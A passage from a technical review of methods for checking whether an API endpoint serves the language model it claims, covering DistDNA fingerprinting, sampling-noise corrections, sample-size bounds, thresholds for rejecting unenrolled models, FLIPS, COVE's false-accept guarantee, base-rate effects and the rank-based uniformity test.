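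For few-shot verification, 81.29% is the relevant figure, because the classifier needs retraining for every new checkpoint. If a verifier accepted a claim only when the claimed checkpoint was the nearest, the false reject rate in this test would be 18.71%. If those errors were spread evenly over the other 114 checkpoints, an impostor claiming to be one particular checkpoint would pass only about 0.16% of the time. But the errors are probably not spread evenly, and a provider could improve its chance of passing by substituting a close relative of the claimed checkpoint. Every probe in this test came from an enrolled checkpoint, so the result does not measure how well DistDNA rejects unseen models, which Hu and colleagues tested separately.

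Much of DistDNA's accuracy comes from averages. A version that needs less computation averages the four vectors for each prompt and measures the ordinary distance between the averages, ignoring how the answers spread around them. It scored 80.37%, less than a percentage point below the full kernel. The full kernel helped most on the fifth of probes where rival checkpoints had the most similar averages, but raised accuracy there only from 37.14% to 41.00%.

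The two methods swapped order in a repeat test with new probe answers and the old references. The full method fell from 81.29% to 72.06%, and the averaging version fell to 76.67%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs, which the full kernel is more sensitive to. That explanation is not fully satisfying, because the main test had also kept its probe answers separate from its references. Since only the probe answers changed, the drop is a reason to treat 81.29% as optimistic for everyday use.

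The method also worked on commercial endpoints, recognising 97.64% of probes by nearest reference across 106 services queried in ordinary chat mode. Accuracy was 86.82% on a harder set of 86 services, which included close versions of recent DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models and 64 services with reasoning turned on. Of the 68 errors on this set, 63 were between models in the same family. In both tests the references and probes came from the same services, so the results don't confirm that any service runs the model it advertises.

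### Sampling noise and the 1/R rule

Even two samples from the same model will differ by chance, and this makes their measured distance larger than the true one. Hu and colleagues worked out by how much. If the probe and the reference each contain $R$ answers per prompt, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat d^{\,2}\big]=d^2+\frac{\bar V_{\text{probe}}}{R}+\frac{\bar V_{\text{ref}}}{R}$$

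where $d$ is the true distance and $\bar V$ measures how much a model's answers to a prompt vary, averaged over the prompts. The two extra terms shrink in proportion to $1/R$. Asking more prompts makes the total steadier from one probe to the next but does not shrink these terms, because they depend on the number of answers to each prompt.

In the colour example with the exact-match kernel, $V$ is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 for the authorised model and 0.48 for the impostor. With four answers on each side, a genuine probe has an expected squared distance of 0.42/4 + 0.42/4 = 0.21 from its own reference, although the true squared distance is zero. This noise alone is larger than the true squared distance of 0.18 between the two models. The impostor's expected score is still higher, at 0.405, but with so few answers individual scores will overlap heavily. With 50 answers on each side, the expected scores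 are about 0.017 for a genuine probe and 0.198 for the impostor.

The inflation arises because DistDNA's formula also compares each answer with itself, which always gives a perfect match. Gao and colleagues leave out these self-comparisons, so their estimate is right on average. Hu and colleagues tried the equivalent correction, which improved identification in some conditions and worsened it in others.

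When the verifier only ranks candidates, noise from the probe is the same for all of them and cancels out, but noise from the references remains and favors models whose answers vary little. If the verifier compares the distance with a fixed limit, there is also the problem that a limit chosen for four answers per prompt will be too generous for sixteen.

With a fixed budget, then, a verifier can ask many prompts once or a few prompts repeatedly. Hu and colleagues compared the options on 30 checkpoints, using the trained classifier and 80 answers per probe:

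| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 92.37% |
| 40 | 2 | 97.46% |
| 20 | 4 | 98.99% |
| 10 | 8 | 98.57% |
| 5 | 16 | 99.77% |

Repetition clearly helped. However, five prompts have only a small advantage over twenty, and a provider can recognise a set of five more easily. The smaller set also gives the verifier less protection if one prompt is uninformative.

### How much decoding settings matter

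Hu and colleagues enrolled each checkpoint at several settings because changing the temperature can look like changing the model. They measured this effect on 41 checkpoints, collecting 32 sets of answers to 100 prompts for each combination of checkpoint and setting. They embedded the answers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group of 32, and compared the distributions by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

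Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a checkpoint by 0.975 on average, more than the 0.943 between two different checkpoints from the same family sampled at the same settings. Lowering it to 0.7 moved a checkpoint by 0.992, about the same as the 0.988 between checkpoints from different families. Changing top-p had less effect. At temperature 0.7, reducing top-p from 1 to 0.7 moved a checkpoint by 0.921.

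These distances are all close to the maximum and need careful interpretation. When Hu and colleagues compared two groups of 32 examples from the same checkpoint at the same settings, the distance should have been near zero, but it was 0.728. Each fitted distribution had 128 dimensions, far too many to estimate well from 32 examples, so a large part of every distance is estimation error. With 64 examples, the distance fell to 0.952 for lowering the temperature to 0.8 and to 0.889 for related checkpoints. The order stayed the same, and a different distance measure also gave a larger value for the temperature change than for related checkpoints. It is fair to conclude that a modest change in temperature moves a model about as far as switching to a related checkpoint, but the precise values are much less meaningful.

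A reference collected at a single setting is risky if the verifier does not control the endpoint's settings. In the study of 30 checkpoints, going from one reference per checkpoint to eight raised the classifier's accuracy from 82.21% to 98.96%, although this meant storing eight times as many answers. Some settings were still difficult. At temperature 1, accuracy was 100% with top-p at 0.8 but 77.08% with top-p at 1, where the model's answers vary the most.

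Enrolling a checkpoint at many settings gives an impostor's probe more references to land near. As with LLMmap, acceptance then reveals little about the configuration, so references spread across settings suit only a claim about the checkpoint. A claim that includes the settings requires references at exactly those settings and a test like the one from Gao and colleagues.

### How many answers a decision needs

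The colour example also shows roughly how many answers it takes to tell two models apart. Suppose for now that the verifier knows both distributions exactly, and that the genuine model answers "red" with probability 0.7 and the impostor with probability 0.4. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) restates the classic result that the best possible rule is then a likelihood-ratio test. The verifier calculates how probable the received answers are under each model and accepts the claim if they are sufficiently more probable under the genuine one.

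The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common:

$$\rho=\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}=\sqrt{0.7\times0.4}+\sqrt{0.3\times0.6}\approx0.953$$

For $n$ independent answers, the coefficient is $\rho^n$. The best test's false accept and false reject rates sum to the overlap between the two models' distributions over sequences of $n$ answers, which is at most $\rho^n$. After 50 answers, this sum is therefore at most $0.953^{50}$, or about 0.092.

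The bound is conservative. With 50 answers, the test that minimises the sum of the two error rates accepts the claim if at least 28 are red. Calculated directly, its false reject rate is about 1.2% and its false accept rate is about 1.6%, which add up to 0.028.

Detecting a closer impostor takes far more answers. If it says "red" with probability 0.6, the coefficient rises to 0.994, and reaching the same bound takes about 430 answers. For two equally likely candidates, Pensia and colleagues give the number of answers needed as $\log(1/\delta)/(1-\rho)$, up to a constant factor, where $\delta$ is the acceptable error. Using several prompts helps because the coefficients multiply, so one prompt on which the models differ sharply can be as informative as dozens on which they nearly agree. These calculations require independent answers, so repeated copies of a cached reply add no information.

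In practice, the verifier has to estimate the genuine model's distribution from stored answers. With 20 of them, the estimated probability of "red" has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/20}$, or about 0.10. Collecting more probe answers doesn't reduce this error, because they only improve the verifier's estimate of the endpoint's distribution. About 11% of the time, a sample of 20 will contain 11 reds or fewer, which puts the reference at or below 0.55, the halfway point between the genuine model and the impostor. The impostor is then at least as close to the reference as the genuine model is, so a verifier that goes by distance alone cannot tell them apart correctly, even with unlimited access to the endpoint.

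Storing 80 answers instead of 20 would halve the standard error. Adding prompts would also help, since a reference that is inaccurate on one prompt by chance will usually be accurate on others.

Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, studied the general problem of deciding which of two sources produced a probe when both are known only from samples. Let $n$ be the number of stored answers from each source, $m$ the number of probe answers, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two distributions (0.3 in the colour example). For several broad families of distributions, and ignoring constant factors, a reliable decision requires

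$$m\gtrsim\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n\gtrsim n_0,\qquad mn\gtrsim n_0^2$$

where $n_0$ is the number of answers needed to check a sample against a single, fully known distribution. Stored answers and probe answers can therefore replace each other to some extent, but each has a minimum. A verifier that wants to get by with the fewest possible probe answers must store enough to estimate both distributions accurately. If it can afford a larger probe, it can store far fewer.

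*Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023) reports the same trade-off on real data. In tests on language models, Gao and colleagues kept the probe at 250 answers and increased the stored reference from 250 to as many as 10,000, but their test became only slightly better at detecting altered models.

Stored answers from a suspected substitute can also reduce the number of probe answers a verifier needs. *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers the case in which a verifier has many samples from one source and fewer from the other. Suppose two clearly different models choose among 10,000 possible answers, and the verifier has stored 10,000 answers from the authorised model and 1,000 from the substitute. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about 10 probe answers if it uses both sets and about 100 if it ignores the substitute's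 answers. It gets this reduction only if it has correctly guessed which model the provider would substitute.

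## Setting the threshold and rejecting unenrolled models

A verifier that accepts whenever the claimed model has the nearest reference can pass an unenrolled impostor, since some reference is always nearest. Hu and colleagues show that DistDNA is certain to rank the right model first if every estimated squared distance is within $\eta$ of its true value and the right model is closer than every rival by more than $2\eta$. But if the right model isn't among the references, the ranking produces a wrong name, and Hu and colleagues warn that such a mistake can cause reputational and legal harm.

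One fix is to require the nearest reference to be close as well, but what counts as close differs from model to model.

### Why one distance threshold does not suit every model

Distances are noisier for models whose answers vary more. Suppose a verifier asks two authorised models for a colour and compares four probe answers with four reference answers from each model, using the exact-match kernel. Model A answers "red" 95% of the time and "blue" otherwise, so a genuine probe has an expected squared distance of about 0.05 from its reference. Model B picks evenly among five colours, so the expected squared distance for its genuine probes is 0.40.

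Suppose an impostor claims to be model A but answers "red" only 65% of the time. Its expected squared distance from A's reference is about 0.32, which is smaller than that of B's genuine probes from B's own reference. With many prompts of this kind, the scores would settle near these averages, so a threshold of 0.45 would accept both the impostor and B's genuine probes, and a threshold of 0.20 would reject both.

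Real models show similar differences in scale. Hu and colleagues compared checkpoints by squared Hellinger distance and found that the average distance between related checkpoints ranged from 0.913 in one family to 0.996 in another, while the average between unrelated checkpoints was 0.988. Even allowing for estimation error, checkpoints in the same family can apparently be as far apart as unrelated ones.

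A threshold can also fail because conditions change after it is set. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clear photographs and then applied it to degraded ones. The system still rejected nearly everyone who was not enrolled, but it recognized fewer than 2% of the people who were. For a language model, an unannounced change in sampling temperature could have the same effect.

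### Adapting the decision to the model

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each authorised model. The verifier collects $n$ extra genuine probes, scores them against the stored references and sorts the scores from closest to farthest. To accept a share $a$ of genuine probes, it uses the score in position $\lceil (n+1)a\rceil$ as the threshold. As long as later genuine probes come from the same conditions, it will accept at least that share on average.

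Setting the threshold at the farthest score among 19 extra probes gives an acceptance rate of 95%. DistDNA uses 80 answers per probe, so this requires 1,520 answers in addition to the references. With eight extra probes, the highest acceptance rate that can be guaranteed is 8/9, or about 89%. This method needs no samples from other models, but it controls only the false reject rate.

A verifier can also ask whether the claimed model is much closer than its rivals. If $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest model and $d_2$ the distance to the runner-up, Hu and colleagues use the margin

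$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2+d_1}$$

together with $d_1$ to estimate how likely the nearest match is to be correct. In a test with 30 enrolled checkpoints, they then discarded the least certain matches. Keeping 85.6% of probes left an error rate of 3.1%, and keeping 49.4% left no errors. All the probes came from enrolled models, however. An unenrolled model at distances of 0.60 and 0.90 has a margin of 0.2, exactly the same as a genuine probe at 0.10 and 0.15, so the margin alone would not reveal it.

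Speaker verification uses rivals differently, by putting each similarity score on a scale set by a cohort of other speakers. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, describes a symmetric version:

$$g(u,v)=\frac12\left[\frac{g_0(u,v)-\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}+\frac{g_0(u,v)-\mu(v)}{\sigma(v)}\right]$$

Here $g_0(u,v)$ is the raw similarity between the probe and the reference, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each one's similarities to the cohort. A similarity of 0.80 is much more unusual for a reference with a cohort mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, where it is three standard deviations above the mean, than for a reference with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, where it is only one above.

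Normalisation does not always help. Khazem tested the formula above and a second one that subtracts each sample's average similarity to its ten closest cohort members. On product photographs, the second formula raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 5.8% to 22.0% at the same limit on false accepts. Across all the settings tested, however, the second formula lowered that share in 24% of cases and the first in 26%. The verifier therefore has to check on separate data whether normalisation helps with its own models.

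A learned rejection gate is a small classifier that combines several such clues. It uses the pattern of distances between the probe and all the references to estimate whether the probe's source is enrolled. Training it requires examples from both enrolled and unenrolled models. The verifier can create the unenrolled examples by temporarily removing an enrolled model from the references and treating it as unenrolled.

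Pangelinan and colleagues replace the score threshold with agreement among ten face matchers, which share a design but started training from different weights. They treat a person as enrolled only if all ten matchers return the same name. With clear photographs, this rule rejected 92–94% of people who weren't enrolled and recognised at least 99.9% of those who were. With the most degraded photographs, it recognised only 28–46% of enrolled people, although its overall accuracy was about the same as that of a threshold tuned for those conditions. A language-model verifier could apply the same rule with several text encoders, but the encoders might well all give the same wrong name to a close relative of an enrolled model.

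The remedies need different data:

| Remedy | Extra data from the authorised model | Data from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold | Genuine probes | None |
| Comparison with rivals | None | References or a cohort |
| Learned gate | Genuine probes | Other enrolled models, some of which play the outsider |
| Agreement among matchers | None, but each matcher needs its own references | References |
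| Network trained to be unsure about unfamiliar input | Training data | Curated examples of outsiders |

Only the last of these remedies requires true outsiders for training. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that such examples are hard to choose well, because the outsiders that appear in use are the ones that were absent from training. Measuring a false accept rate requires outsiders whichever remedy the verifier chooses.

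### DistDNA's rejection audit

Hu and colleagues tested a distance threshold and a learned gate on 30 models they had not used while designing the gate. They split the models into five groups of six. Each group in turn served as the unenrolled models while the other 24 models were enrolled. This gave 600 unenrolled and 2,400 enrolled probes, each with 80 answers.

The gate was fitted only on enrolled models. Practice cases were made by removing one, two or four of these models from the references. In some cases the probe's true model stayed in the references along with its closest rival, and in others only the rival stayed. The gate therefore had to learn what a probe looks like when the references contain a close relative of its true model but not the true model itself. Its inputs included the distance to the nearest reference, the gap to the runner-up, the agreement between prompts and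 the variability of the answers.

To set the threshold, they scored 192 further probes from enrolled models, eight from each. For a target of accepting 95% of enrolled probes, the threshold was the 184th smallest score. They set the thresholds for the plain distance rule the same way, so that rule also used one threshold for all 24 models.

The table gives all the error rates. "Full kernel" is DistDNA's main method, and "averages" is the version that compares only the average answer to each prompt. A false accept here means the verifier gave an unenrolled model any of the 24 names.

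| Method | Rule | Target acceptance | False accept rate | False reject rate | Enrolled probes accepted under the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Released detector | Default | 53.00% | 47.58% | 43.00% |
| Averages | Distance | 95% | 82.25% | 5.02% | 83.27% |
| Averages | Gate | 95% | 57.83% | 3.75% | 86.44% |
| Full kernel | Distance | 95% | 83.50% | 4.96% | 83.04% |
| Full kernel | Gate | 95% | 52.17% | 3.79% | 86.35% |
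| Averages | Distance | 90% | 74.58% | 11.33% | 78.98% |
| Averages | Gate | 90% | 34.67% | 7.58% | 84.85% |
| Full kernel | Distance | 90% | 75.75% | 11.42% | 78.65% |
| Full kernel | Gate | 90% | 35.50% | 7.29% | 84.81% |
| Averages | Distance | 80% | 65.75% | 19.88% | 71.85% |
| Averages | Gate | 80% | 17.75% | 14.67% | 80.54% |
| Full kernel | Distance | 80% | 65.83% | 20.15% | 71.25% |
| Full kernel | Gate | 80% | 18.25% | 15.50% | 79.63% |

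The distance threshold rejected about 5% of enrolled probes, as its target required, but it accepted more than four in five unenrolled ones. Even when it rejected a fifth of enrolled probes, it accepted two-thirds of unenrolled ones. The gate was clearly better at every target. But at the 95% target it still accepted about half of the unenrolled probes, so Hu and colleagues' description of it as handling unseen models "effectively" is generous.

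The comparison with LLMmap also favours DistDNA, because Hu and colleagues fitted DistDNA's gate and threshold to the enrolled models in each test but ran LLMmap's pretrained detector at its default setting.

These rates would be different for a verifier checking one claimed name. The verifier would reject a genuine probe if the gate rejected the probe or if the probe was nearer to another model. With the full kernel and the 95% target, the false reject rate would therefore be 13.65% instead of 3.79%.

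The false accept rate would fall, because an unenrolled probe would pass only if the claimed model were its nearest match. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the 24 names, about 2.2% of unenrolled probes would pass under any given name. Siblings of the claimed model would probably pass more often, but the audit does not report their rate.

The gate also needs a lot of data for a few-shot method. Each enrolled model supplied 640 answers for references, another 640 for fitting the gate and another 640 for setting the threshold.

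### FLIPS and the problem of sibling configurations

Impostors are harder to reject when the claim is about an exact configuration, because the impostor may be the same model with a different temperature or system prompt. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FLIPS* with 237 configurations of 25 open models. They varied the temperature in steps of 0.2, used four system prompts, and included some copies that were quantised and some that had their safety refusals removed.

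FLIPS prompts a model for 500 random symbols drawn from two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer to zeros and ones. It calculates statistics from a standard suite for checking random number generators, along with 25 others, such as how often the sequence switches symbol. One classifier uses these statistics to identify the model and another identifies the configuration. Enrolling a new configuration requires retraining, so FLIPS does not meet the few-shot requirement.

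The paper exists in two versions with very different results. The first reported that FLIPS identified 96% of samples correctly in a closed set and 90% in an open set, using eight sequences per probe. A data error had inflated both figures. Some of the statistics are undefined for certain sequences, and the code had replaced each missing value with the average for that sequence's own configuration, calculated before the split into training and test data. The filled-in values therefore revealed the correct configuration. Without this leak, the original method's closed-set accuracy fell from 96.2% to 24.6%.

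Richardeau and colleagues later improved the method and corrected the paper, and the results below come from the corrected version. With 300 training sequences per configuration and 32 sequences per probe, closed-set accuracy was between 71% and 82%, depending on the pair of words. Open-set accuracy was 65.9%. The area under the curve (AUC) for separating enrolled from unseen configurations was 0.684. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random unseen sample as less familiar than a random enrolled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

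Even without the leak, the system could have had an open-set accuracy of 90% and a low AUC, because only 9.6% of the test samples came from unseen configurations. A system that named every enrolled sample correctly and never answered "unseen" would be 90.4% accurate but unable to reject anything. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of unseen samples, so it is a better measure of rejection.

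The corrected detector flagged 41.1% of unseen samples, and 22.9% of the samples it flagged were unseen. In a test of 1,000 samples, it would catch about 39 of the 96 unseen ones and wrongly flag about 133 of the 904 enrolled ones. Like DistDNA's gate, it learned from enrolled configurations treated as unseen. Richardeau and colleagues set its threshold to catch half of these, but it caught a smaller share of the samples that were actually unseen.

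Most of the difficulty comes from siblings, which are enrolled configurations that differ from an unseen one in a single attribute. Unseen configurations usually had a sibling, and the classifier tended to mistake them for it. When Richardeau and colleagues removed the siblings from the enrolled set, the AUC rose from 0.688 to 0.851 on the splits where they could compare results with and without siblings. A verifier that only needs to confirm the checkpoint could ignore many of these confusions, but they matter if it must also confirm the temperature or system prompt.

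### A guarantee on false accepts

The false accept rates of DistDNA and FLIPS are measurements on particular models, and they may not hold for others. Khazem's method, COVE, instead comes with a mathematical guarantee. It was designed for deciding whether two images show the same thing, and it works as follows:

1. Collect one sample from each of $m$ other identities.
2. Add the probe and the reference. There are now $m+2$ samples, which form $N=\frac{(m+2)(m+1)}{2}$ pairs.
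3. Score the similarity of every pair with the same symmetric function.
4. Accept the claim if the probe and reference rank among the $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ most similar pairs, where $\alpha$ is the highest false accept rate the verifier will tolerate. Ties count against the claim.

If the probe comes from an impostor, all $m+2$ samples have different sources. As long as the verifier drew them all in the same way, the probe-reference pair is no more likely to rank highly than any other pair. Its chance of ranking in the top $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ is at most $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor/N$, and so at most $\alpha$.

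The probe, the reference and 20 other identities form 231 pairs. To keep false accepts below 1%, the verifier accepts only if the probe-reference pair is one of the two most similar. This guarantees a false-accept rate of at most 2/231, or 0.87%.

Fixing a threshold in advance is much less efficient if it must give the same guarantee. One valid way to set one is to divide the 20 identities into ten separate pairs, but this method cannot accept anything unless the tolerated rate is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

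The reason is that some identities, called hubs, resemble many others. A small calibration set will often contain no hub, so a threshold based on it can be too lenient when a hub appears as an impostor. Suppose a hub reaches a high similarity score against a share $\rho$ of the population. Khazem proves that a threshold with the guarantee can be lenient enough to accept that score in at most

$$\frac{(m+2)\,\alpha}{2\rho}$$

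of calibration sets without a hub. For 20 identities, a 1% limit and a hub that resembles half the population, this is 22%. COVE avoids the problem by also comparing the probe with the other 20 samples. A hub will score highly against many of them, which pushes the pair being tested down the ranking.

Khazem checked the guarantee on six image collections with eight encoders. Across 903 comparisons, the median ratio of the measured false accept rate to the guaranteed rate was 1.001. Setting the threshold from all pairs in the calibration set, which is common practice, produced false accept rates up to 2.87 times the target.

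COVE's guarantee depends on two conditions that would be hard to meet when verifying language models. The impostor and the claimed model must be like random draws from the same population as the calibration models, and the verifier must collect all the samples in the same way. When Khazem calibrated on some product categories and tested on others, the false accept rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its guaranteed level. A provider that substitutes a cheap model from the same family as the claimed one is not drawing at random, and Khazem says that the guarantee does not cover deliberate look-alikes. DistDNA also breaks the second condition, because it keeps the nearest of eight references while the probe is a single sample at one setting.

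The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn, so the rate with its actual set can exceed the guaranteed level. In Khazem's experiments, this typically happened in 46% of draws.

### Counting impostor models, not probes

The title *Identities, Not Pairs* refers to the mistake of treating pairs of models as independent, which can make any measured false accept rate look too certain. A set of 165 models forms 13,530 pairs, but each model appears in 164 of them. If one model resembles many others, all its pairs will tend to produce errors together.

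Repeated probes from one impostor model may not be independent evidence of the false accept rate. Suppose a verifier tests four unrelated impostor models with 300 probes each and rejects all 1,200. If the probes were independent, the false accept rate would be below 0.25% with 95% confidence. But probes from one model may nearly always get the same verdict, in which case the other 299 from each model add almost no information about whether the verifier would reject a different impostor.

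If each model counts once, the verifier has only four independent results. When a share $p$ of all impostor models would pass, the chance of seeing no false accepts among $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For four impostor models, the bound is 53%, so a verifier that rejected all four could still accept about half of all impostor models. Bringing the bound below 1% would require testing 299 independent impostor models with no false accepts. Models from the same family share much of their behaviour, so a list of 299 might contain far fewer independent cases.

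The 600 unenrolled probes in the DistDNA audit came from only 30 models, with 20 probes from each. If all the probes were independent, the gate's false accept rate of 52.17% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If all 20 probes from each model received the same verdict, the margin would be about 18 points.

### What a rejection means when substitution is rare

With Bruckner's error rates, most rejections would be wrong if 5% of endpoints were dishonest. For any share $\pi$ of substituted endpoints, Bayes' rule gives

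$$P(\text{substituted}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{false accept rate})}{\pi\,(1-\text{false accept rate})+(1-\pi)\,\text{false reject rate}}$$

Suppose that 2% of endpoints are substituted, and that the verifier has a false accept rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 endpoints:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
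| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 rejections, or about 27%, are real substitutions. Catching every substitute would raise this share to just 29%, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of honest endpoints. Reducing the false reject rate to 1% would raise the share to 65%.

A rejection is more likely to be correct where substitution is common. If half the endpoints were substituted, about 95% of rejections would be correct. A verifier can therefore trust a rejection more when checking resellers with a poor record than when routinely checking established providers.

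Retesting rejected endpoints may also help. If the two checks made errors independently, about 87% of endpoints that failed both would be real substitutions. But an endpoint that serves the claimed model and failed because of an unusual sampling temperature will probably fail again for the same reason. To be useful, the second check needs different sources of error, for example by using a newly collected reference or another method. Hu and colleagues recommend that anyone acting on an attribution obtain supporting documents or evidence from the model's weights, and give the provider a way to contest the attribution.

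## Testing an endpoint against a local copy of the model

If the authorised model's weights are public, a verifier can run its own copy. It can then generate reference samples for any prompt during the check, with the temperature and system prompt the operator claims to use, instead of relying on a fixed set of prompts and stored answers.

A verifier with a local copy of the model can calculate how likely the model was to write a particular answer. The verifier runs the endpoint's text through the copy and reads the probability the copy gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Stored samples of longer answers can't provide these probabilities.

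This approach needs a graphics processor and rules out closed models such as GPT-5.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one endpoint answer per prompt. For each prompt, the verifier generates 100 answers with its local copy, scores all the answers, and ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones.

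At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of the most likely tokens scores 0. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores, including plain likelihood, and this one separated models best.

If $a$ of the $m$ local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and $b$ have the same score, the endpoint's answer gets the position

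$$r=\frac{a+U\,b}{m}$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If four local answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 and the endpoint's answer scores 1.1, the endpoint's answer scores higher than three of the four, so $r$ is 0.75. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, all five answers come from the same distribution, so the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any of the five ranks. With 100 local answers, the steps between possible values of $r$ are so small that $r$ is practically uniform between 0 and 1. This is true of every prompt, however predictable its answers are, so the verifier can pool the values of $r$ from 100 different prompts. Gao and colleagues' test needs repeated answers to the same prompt, which a provider could more easily notice.

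A substitute that often picks words the claimed model ranks low will produce positions bunched near 1. A lower temperature will bunch them near 0. The verifier sorts the $n$ positions from lowest to highest, calls them $u_1$ to $u_n$, and measures how far they are from evenly spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, evenly spaced positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02. Positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the usual 5% limit of about 0.46.

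Evenly spread positions don't prove that the models are the same, because very different answers can have the same score.

### How well the rank test works

Zhu and colleagues simulated endpoints that rerouted anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model. At each proportion of rerouted requests, they measured the test's power, the fraction of endpoints it rejects (one minus the false accept rate), then averaged the results across proportions. A test that rejects 5% of endpoints regardless of what they serve scores 0.05. A test that accepts every endpoint rerouting less than 40% of its requests and rejects every endpoint rerouting more scores 0.60.

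The table compares the rank test with an MMD test on everyday prompts. Both used 100 endpoint answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit copy | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit copy | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.04 |

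The rank test had a modest advantage on 4-bit copies, but it did no better than random rejection on the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. It did much better, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90, when the provider added a hidden system prompt meant to disable the model's safety training. It also had more power than the MMD test when Zhu and colleagues swapped one of five small open models for another.

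On live endpoints, the test rejected Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% for a genuine copy on different hardware. These results don't show what the two providers had changed. At Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character and raised the MMD test's rejection rate. That rate fell to 21% once Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

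Neither test needs the provider's help. *DiFR* contrasts such tests, which check only whether answers fit the model's distribution, with checks that also use a shared sampling seed. Some rank tests can work without the model's weights. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) includes one for detecting when a provider switches models mid-conversation. It compares the provider's answers with those the official service gives for the same conversation history.

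### The arithmetic of partial substitution

Averaging results over all substitution shares hides how quickly a test weakens as the share shrinks. Suppose each answer gets a score with variance 1 and a mean of 0 under the claimed model and 1 under the substitute. The average of $n$ scores then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. To reject only 5% of honest endpoints, the verifier must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above 0. To catch 90% of dishonest endpoints, the verifier needs their true average to be 1.282 standard errors above that threshold.

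If the provider sends only a share $\rho$ of requests to the substitute, the true average is $\rho$ instead of 1. The number of answers needed is therefore

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{\rho}\right)^2\approx\frac{8.6}{\rho^2}$$

| Share of requests substituted | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 25% | 140 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 3,400 |

If the substitute's share falls to a tenth, the check needs about a hundred times as many prompts. Mixing two models also adds a little variance, which raises the figure for a 10% share to about 890. The rank test follows the same rule. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts it needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of positions and a uniform one. If only a tenth of the positions come from a substitute, that distance is a tenth as large, so its square is a hundred times smaller.

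An average is a poor way to use the evidence if the substitute sometimes writes an answer that the claimed model would almost never write. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls these answers "tells". If a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ answers is

$$1-(1-\rho q)^m$$

If the provider substitutes another model on 10% of requests, and one in five of the substitute's answers reveals the substitution, 114 answers give a 90% chance of detecting it, compared with 860 in the earlier example. If the provider substitutes on 5% of requests, the number of answers needed only doubles, to about 230.

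This works only if the claimed model very rarely produces tells. To keep the false reject rate at 5% over 114 answers, an honest endpoint must produce them less than once in about 2,200 answers. A few hundred stored references are too few to show that an answer is that rare, but a local copy can assign it a probability and generate thousands of genuine answers for comparison.

Some substitutes can't be reliably detected from individual high-scoring answers. If the scores in the first example follow a normal distribution, only 2.3% of the substitute's answers score above 3, compared with 0.13% of genuine ones. At 10% substitution, the verifier would need about 1,000 answers for a 90% chance of seeing a substitute's answer above 3. An honest endpoint would produce one or two answers above 3 in the same number, on average, so the verifier would do better to average the scores.

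### When many configurations count as honest

The calculations above assume that the verifier knows how an honest endpoint's scores are distributed. But honest providers choose their own temperatures, cut-offs and default system prompts, often without documenting them. The rank test is at least as sensitive to these choices as Gao and colleagues' test, so it can reject an endpoint that runs the right model.

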